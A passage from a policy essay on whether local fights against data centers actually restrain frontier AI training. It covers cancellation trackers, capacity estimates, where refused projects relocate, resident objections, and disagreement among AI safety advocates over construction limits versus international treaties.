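Frontier training also mostly lacks public money. Companies pay for it themselves, and a state tax break for a data center normally comes without conditions on what the company trains. If a federal agency paid a university or national laboratory to train a frontier model, opponents could try Rifkin's argument. But the National Environmental Policy Act is about the physical environment. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission didn't have to consider residents' fear of another accident at Three Mile Island before letting an undamaged reactor there restart. The Act clearly covers bacteria that drift off a potato field but probably not a model that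 deceives its users, so the review might cover electricity and water use and leave out the model.

The lack of a required approval for AI training matters most. Advanced Genetic Sciences took no NIH money for its test, but it still had to apply to the EPA because officials could regulate its bacteria under an old pesticide law. No one has found an existing law that fits training as well. The Commerce Department tried this approach with its export order against Anthropic, but the order applied to finished models rather than training.

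Advance notice might be the easiest of the three to create. A legislature could require developers to announce a large training run before it starts, without giving anyone the power to refuse it. The notice would still need to come early, and NIH's 1982 announcement shows that a notice can go unread. Opponents would also gain less from a short halt. A halt of less than three weeks delayed Berkeley's experiment by a year because potatoes have a planting season, whereas an AI developer could resume training the day a court order expired.

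A city could copy Cambridge and appoint residents to review the AI laboratories within its borders, although SB 53 would limit the rules San Francisco could then adopt. Harvard's scientists worked in the same buildings as their experiments, so Cambridge could inspect both, but engineers at an AI company in San Francisco can start a training run on computers in Texas, which the city could not inspect.

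## Whether stopping data centers restrains frontier AI

Engineers in San Francisco can train a model on computers in Texas, so a town that refuses a data center may only change where the computers go. Whether such refusals restrain frontier AI is the main factual dispute between people who want to fight data centers and people who want laws about models. The answer depends on how much computing capacity opponents stop, whether developers build it elsewhere, and whether opponents can use a hearing about water and noise to object to AI itself.

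### How much opponents stop

Private trackers of local opposition to data centers count different things. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, searches local news, government filings, petitions and social media. Its report *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* calls a project "blocked" if local authorities stopped it or the developer withdrew it because of opposition, and "delayed" if opposition upset its schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only projects canceled after sustained local opposition. Heatmap, an energy news site that sells this research, thinks its totals are too low because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. A third tracker, Relae, counts denials, zoning bans and withdrawals, according to McLaren's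 *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

The later Data Center Watch figures below come from its *Q2 2025 UPDATE* and *Q1 2026*, and from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

| Tracker | Period | What it counted | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | May 2024 to March 2025 | Projects blocked ($18 billion) or delayed ($46 billion) | $64 billion |
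| Data Center Watch | Spring 2025 | 20 projects blocked or delayed | $98 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | At least 75 projects blocked or delayed | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April to June 2026 | 45 projects blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | July to September 2026 | Projects canceled | About $130 billion |
| Relae, in McLaren | July to September 2026 | 16 projects stopped | $64 billion |

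Heatmap's total for the summer of 2026 is twice Relae's for the same three months. Adding the rows together could count some projects twice, because a project delayed in one quarter may be blocked in the next.

A few very large projects account for most of the dollar value of blocked and delayed data centers. In the first report from Data Center Watch, one Arizona project made up $14 billion of the $18 billion blocked, and one in Prince William County, Virginia, made up $24.7 billion of the $46 billion delayed. Some of the delayed projects had already won local approval. Officials in Powhatan County, Virginia, had voted 3 to 2 for a $3 billion data center, but the report still listed it as delayed because it needed a substation and power lines that opponents might contest.

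Opposition is often only one reason a project is delayed or withdrawn. Data Center Watch itself warns that electricity supply, tax incentives and the market also hold projects up. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cites an estimate that half the projects due to open in 2026 will be late, with trouble getting electricity a big reason. A developer that lacks electricity or a tenant might withdraw after an angry hearing and let people believe that residents stopped the project.

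### One quarter of cancellations in gigawatts

Gigawatts measure computing better than dollars do, because some developers include the chips in a project's price and others include only the building. Heatmap counted 4.7 gigawatts of canceled projects in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), and about 3.5 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2026.

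Developers worldwide finished nearly 6 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2025, or about 1.5 gigawatts a quarter, according to Sightline Climate research cited in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). In February 2026 they had 5 gigawatts under construction and due that year. The 3.5 gigawatts of cancellations equaled more than twice the average quarter's completions and 70 percent of that 5 gigawatts.

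That comparison overstates the loss because it sets proposals against buildings, and developers never build many of the projects they propose. Sightline found that up to 11 of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, so builders had started on about 5 gigawatts, or 31 percent. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) counts more than 200 gigawatts of announced projects worldwide and expects just over 100 to be added within five years, or about half. If developers would have built 31 to 50 percent of the canceled capacity, opponents stopped 1.1 to 1.75 gigawatts in the quarter.

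That is still about as much as the industry finished in an average quarter of 2025. But since construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, most of the canceled projects would have opened in 2027 or later, when the industry will probably be finishing much more each quarter.

By the summer of 2026, opponents were canceling projects at a record rate, and companies were leasing data center space at a record rate too. A gigawatt of data center costs very roughly $10 billion without chips and $40 billion or more with them, so the $130 billion that Heatmap counted could represent anything from 3 to 13 gigawatts. Companies leased 13.5 gigawatts in North America in the same quarter, according to figures from the consultancy DatacenterHawk cited in InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). Many of the leased buildings aren't finished, so this isn't a count of working computers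 either, but it does show that companies could still find a great deal of space despite the cancellations.

In May, Fortune (2026) put the blocked projects at 8 to 20 percent of a year's capital spending. It also reported that the credit rating agency Moody's considered the shortage of chips a tighter limit than the shortage of sites. If Moody's is right, a company could lose a site without training any less, because it wouldn't have had the chips to fill the building.

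### Where refused projects go

The developer Tract withdrew the $14 billion project in Arizona in May 2024, after residents of Goodyear and Buckeye fought the rezoning. Three months later it announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the second proposal as a separate project, so it still counts the first as blocked. The first project makes up nearly four-fifths of the blocked investment in that report.

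Other developers keep the same site but change their plans. In November 2024 DC Blox withdrew its application for a $500 million data center of up to 195,000 square feet in Henrico County, Virginia. Three months later it announced plans for a single-story building a third the size, farther from homes and on a part of the property that didn't need rezoning.

Tucson's refusal to annex the site of Project Blue, a data center planned nearby, changed the project's design but did not stop it. In June 2025 Pima County agreed to sell and rezone 290 acres for the project, but the developer, Beale Infrastructure, also wanted the city to annex the site so that it could use city water for cooling. The Tucson council voted unanimously against annexation on August 6. Beale kept the site under the county's jurisdiction and switched to a cooling system that uses very little water. In December the state's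 utility commission approved a contract to supply the project's electricity.

In Salem, Oregon, data center developers turned from state land to private land, which Governor Tina Kotek's first pause didn't cover. Her October pause on pollution permits could affect them if their data centers are large enough to need a permit.

A refusal may also fail to stop a data center from being built. Saline Township, Michigan, turned down a data center planned for OpenAI, then settled when the developer sued. Fortune puts the cost at $16 billion and reports that construction began within weeks of the vote against the project. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that other developers have begun to win such cases.

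These cases show that projects can move, but not how often they do. No tracker follows each canceled project to see whether its developer or intended tenant finds the same capacity elsewhere. Regional figures offer only indirect evidence. In the first half of 2026, Atlanta passed Northern Virginia in data center construction, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*. Builders could have chosen Georgia because Northern Virginia has some of the country's best-organized opponents, or because it is short of power.

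The shift has been larger in Europe, where the Nordic countries' share of the market rose from under 10 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, according to TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026). The share of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin fell to 23 percent. Dublin and Amsterdam had restricted new data centers, but the Nordic countries also have cheap electricity and cold air, so they might have gained without restrictions elsewhere.

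The clearest case of data centers moving abroad is in Southeast Asia. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to early 2022, and developers built nearby in Johor, Malaysia, and on the Indonesian island of Batam. Residents in both places now also object to data centers, according to The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun*, and more than 100 groups protested in 15 European countries in November 2026.

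There is little sign so far that American refusals are driving the industry overseas. According to InfoCom, North America accounted for about 74 percent of the data center capacity leased worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. The Middle East grew fastest for its size but leased only 232 megawatts.

Developers will find it harder to move projects elsewhere if more places restrict data centers in advance. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reported that local and state governments were increasingly doing so before anyone had proposed one. Yet a developer needs only a few willing places with enough power, and companies leased heavily in Texas in the same quarter that its governor paused new grid connections. Opponents would have to win in most of the suitable places to stop the capacity from being built.

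### Who gains when sites are scarce

Developers that already have approved sites should benefit if new ones become hard to find, as National Law Review predicted after the November votes. Data center space is scarce. InfoCom reports a worldwide vacancy rate of 1.8 percent, down from 3.5 percent a year earlier, and Vincent reports 1.4 percent for the main American markets. TechRadar reports that smaller cloud companies specializing in AI in the Asia-Pacific region are paying more than the largest companies do to get space sooner.

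The largest cloud companies can more easily wait for new data centers because, by InfoCom's figures, they already lease 52 gigawatts of capacity and own another 39. Google trains its models in its own data centers, while OpenAI and Anthropic have long contracts with cloud companies. A new AI developer without such contracts would have to look for space when almost none is available.

Investors don't seem to have treated scarcity as a reason to buy. In the third quarter of 2026, 138 funds sold all their data center stocks and 119 bought them for the first time, according to CNA's *Investors cooled on data center stocks in third quarter, filings show* (2026). But these stocks include owners like Digital Realty as well as companies like Vertiv, which sells equipment for new data centers and would lose business if construction slowed. The filings don't give the funds' reasons.

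Whether this advantage is a drawback depends on why someone opposes data centers. Someone who fears a race among many AI developers might accept a market with fewer of them, but someone who objects to the power of the largest companies would have helped protect those companies from competitors.

### What a shortage would do to training

Developers use only part of their computing power to train new models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which roughly $5 billion went to research and development and $2 billion to serving customers. Most of the research spending went to experiments rather than the final training of the models OpenAI released. The proportions have probably changed since, because many more people now use these models.

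Local opponents have no influence over how a developer responds to a shortage of computing capacity. A developer that gets 10 percent less capacity than it planned doesn't have to cut its main training run by 10 percent. It could limit how much customers use its models, raise prices, or postpone some experiments. It might also decide that it needs the revenue and shrink the training run instead.

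Developers also learn to do more with the same computers. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, after a year a developer with a fixed stock of chips could do what would have taken 2.8 times as many chips at the start. The computing capacity of the largest data center has been doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. Together, the two trends would multiply the effective computing power at the largest site by about nine in a year.

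No campaign has come close to stopping all growth in the largest data centers. Even if one succeeded, better methods would give developers the equivalent of nearly three times the computing power after a year. The gain might be smaller, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and they would have fewer computers to run them on. But a company could still add computing power without opening a new building, by replacing old chips with more efficient ones.

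A data center that opponents stop in December 2026 would probably not have opened before the end of 2027, so stopping it can't affect the models that companies are training now. It could affect later models if the company doesn't find another site in time.

### What residents object to

Opponents of data centers may talk about water while worrying about AI, much as many Californians feared reactor accidents when the Supreme Court let the state refuse reactors because of their cost in 1983. To find out what residents say, Rauh, Reece and Simko collected nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings in 48 states for *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing* (2026), and found 1,707 meetings that discussed data centers. After coding 128 short passages by hand, they had a language model sort about 10,000 passages by topic, speaker and tone.

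Land use, electricity, infrastructure and water were among the most common topics, and each came up in roughly 25 to 40 percent of the meetings. Noise and traffic came up in 10 to 15 percent. Positive comments outnumbered negative ones by about 25 percentage points when only officials spoke, but negative comments led by about 60 points when members of the public did most of the talking.

The study can't show how often people object to AI itself, because its list of topics didn't include that objection. The safety category covered fire, hazardous materials and similar local dangers, so a warning about superintelligence would not have fitted any category. Speakers at a zoning hearing also have a reason to leave out such warnings, since the board can't lawfully base its decision on them.

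People posting on Reddit have no such reason. Koyama, Chen and Saxena used a language model to classify 798 Reddit posts about data centers for *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026). About 31 percent were against data centers, 12 percent were in favor, and the rest took no side. Of the posts against, 43 percent were mainly about scarce resources such as water and power, and 34 percent were mainly about secrecy and the way officials approve projects. 13 percent expressed political opposition, including calls for a moratorium, and 8 percent were about who profits and who pays.

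AI's effects on society don't appear as a separate group here either, but the method may have hidden them. The researchers told the model to count news of a rejected project and complaints about resources, costs or health as opposition, but gave no such instruction for complaints about AI. They then grouped the model's short explanations of each post instead of the posts themselves. Some of the comments they quote do object to AI itself, including one from a person upset that people "can't opt out of AI" when they search or shop online.

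National polls mostly measure how many people object to data centers. Gallup found in 2026 that 70 percent of Americans were opposed, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported an August poll by Heatmap and Embold Research in which 75 percent said they would oppose a data center near their home. A year earlier, about half said so. Denning lists AI's threat to jobs among people's reasons for objecting, along with power bills, land and water. A more useful poll would ask opponents whether they would accept a quiet data center that paid for its own electricity, which would show how many of them a company couldn't satisfy by changing the building.

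### Pressure for a national law, or a settlement over bills

Brookings suggests that the local movement could grow to shape national AI policy. It quotes a Vox headline, "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers." On this view, a council's refusal is useful even if the developer builds elsewhere, because it shows politicians that voters are angry. The Reddit study partly supports this, because the opposing posts that drew the most votes and comments were about Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a national pause.

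Elections give opponents of data centers more influence than fighting one project at a time. According to The Straits Times, Democrats won the governor's races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to pause or rein in data centers. People who began by fighting a single project have helped elect officials with power over a whole state.

John Egan, writing for the market research firm Industrial Info Resources, thinks the opposition has less to do with technology. He compares it to the resistance to fracking, wind farms and transmission lines, which also involved worries about land, water, noise and electricity prices. If he is right, a company can settle the dispute with cheaper power and quieter fans. Beale changed Project Blue's cooling system to address the objection to its water use, and DC Blox moved its building away from homes. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to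 Data Center Backlash* expresses doubt that companies have done enough to prevent more local bans, but they have plenty of money to offer better terms.

The federal law that President Trump signed on December 3 looks more like Egan's settlement than a step toward regulating AI. It deals with household bills and permits, and doesn't restrict what a company may train. If opposition falls where bills stop rising, that will be good evidence that most residents were objecting to the bills. If opposition continues there, legislators will have more reason to think that people want something done about AI.

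Residents can want both, but a company needs to satisfy only enough of them to win a council vote. Those it satisfies may then stop coming to meetings, leaving the people most worried about AI models without their support.

### The disagreement among AI safety advocates

People who fear superintelligence disagree about how much effort to put into opposing data centers. Some politicians who share their concerns, including Sanders and Representative-elect Will Lawrence, want to restrain both data center construction and the AI models themselves.

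Limiting construction has one advantage over limiting training. If companies had to stop training but kept installing chips, they could begin much larger training runs as soon as the limit ended. Safety researchers call this unused capacity a compute overhang. Halting construction would leave a smaller overhang, provided the chips didn't go to another country instead.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants superintelligence banned, has put its effort into an international agreement instead. Its 2025 draft would cap the computing power used for training and have governments monitor all but small clusters of AI chips. PauseAI, a campaign group, also wants a treaty that covers the training of the most powerful models. Local refusals of data centers could help such proposals by making AI a larger political issue. But they could make a treaty harder to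 enforce if they pushed chips into countries outside it.

Some people close to the AI safety movement also distrust the arguments that win local fights. Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism group in Washington, D.C., argued in 2025 that most of the alarming claims about AI's water use are misleading. Some data centers do strain local water supplies. But advocates who exaggerate the problem to stop a data center may lose credibility they will need when testifying about AI models.
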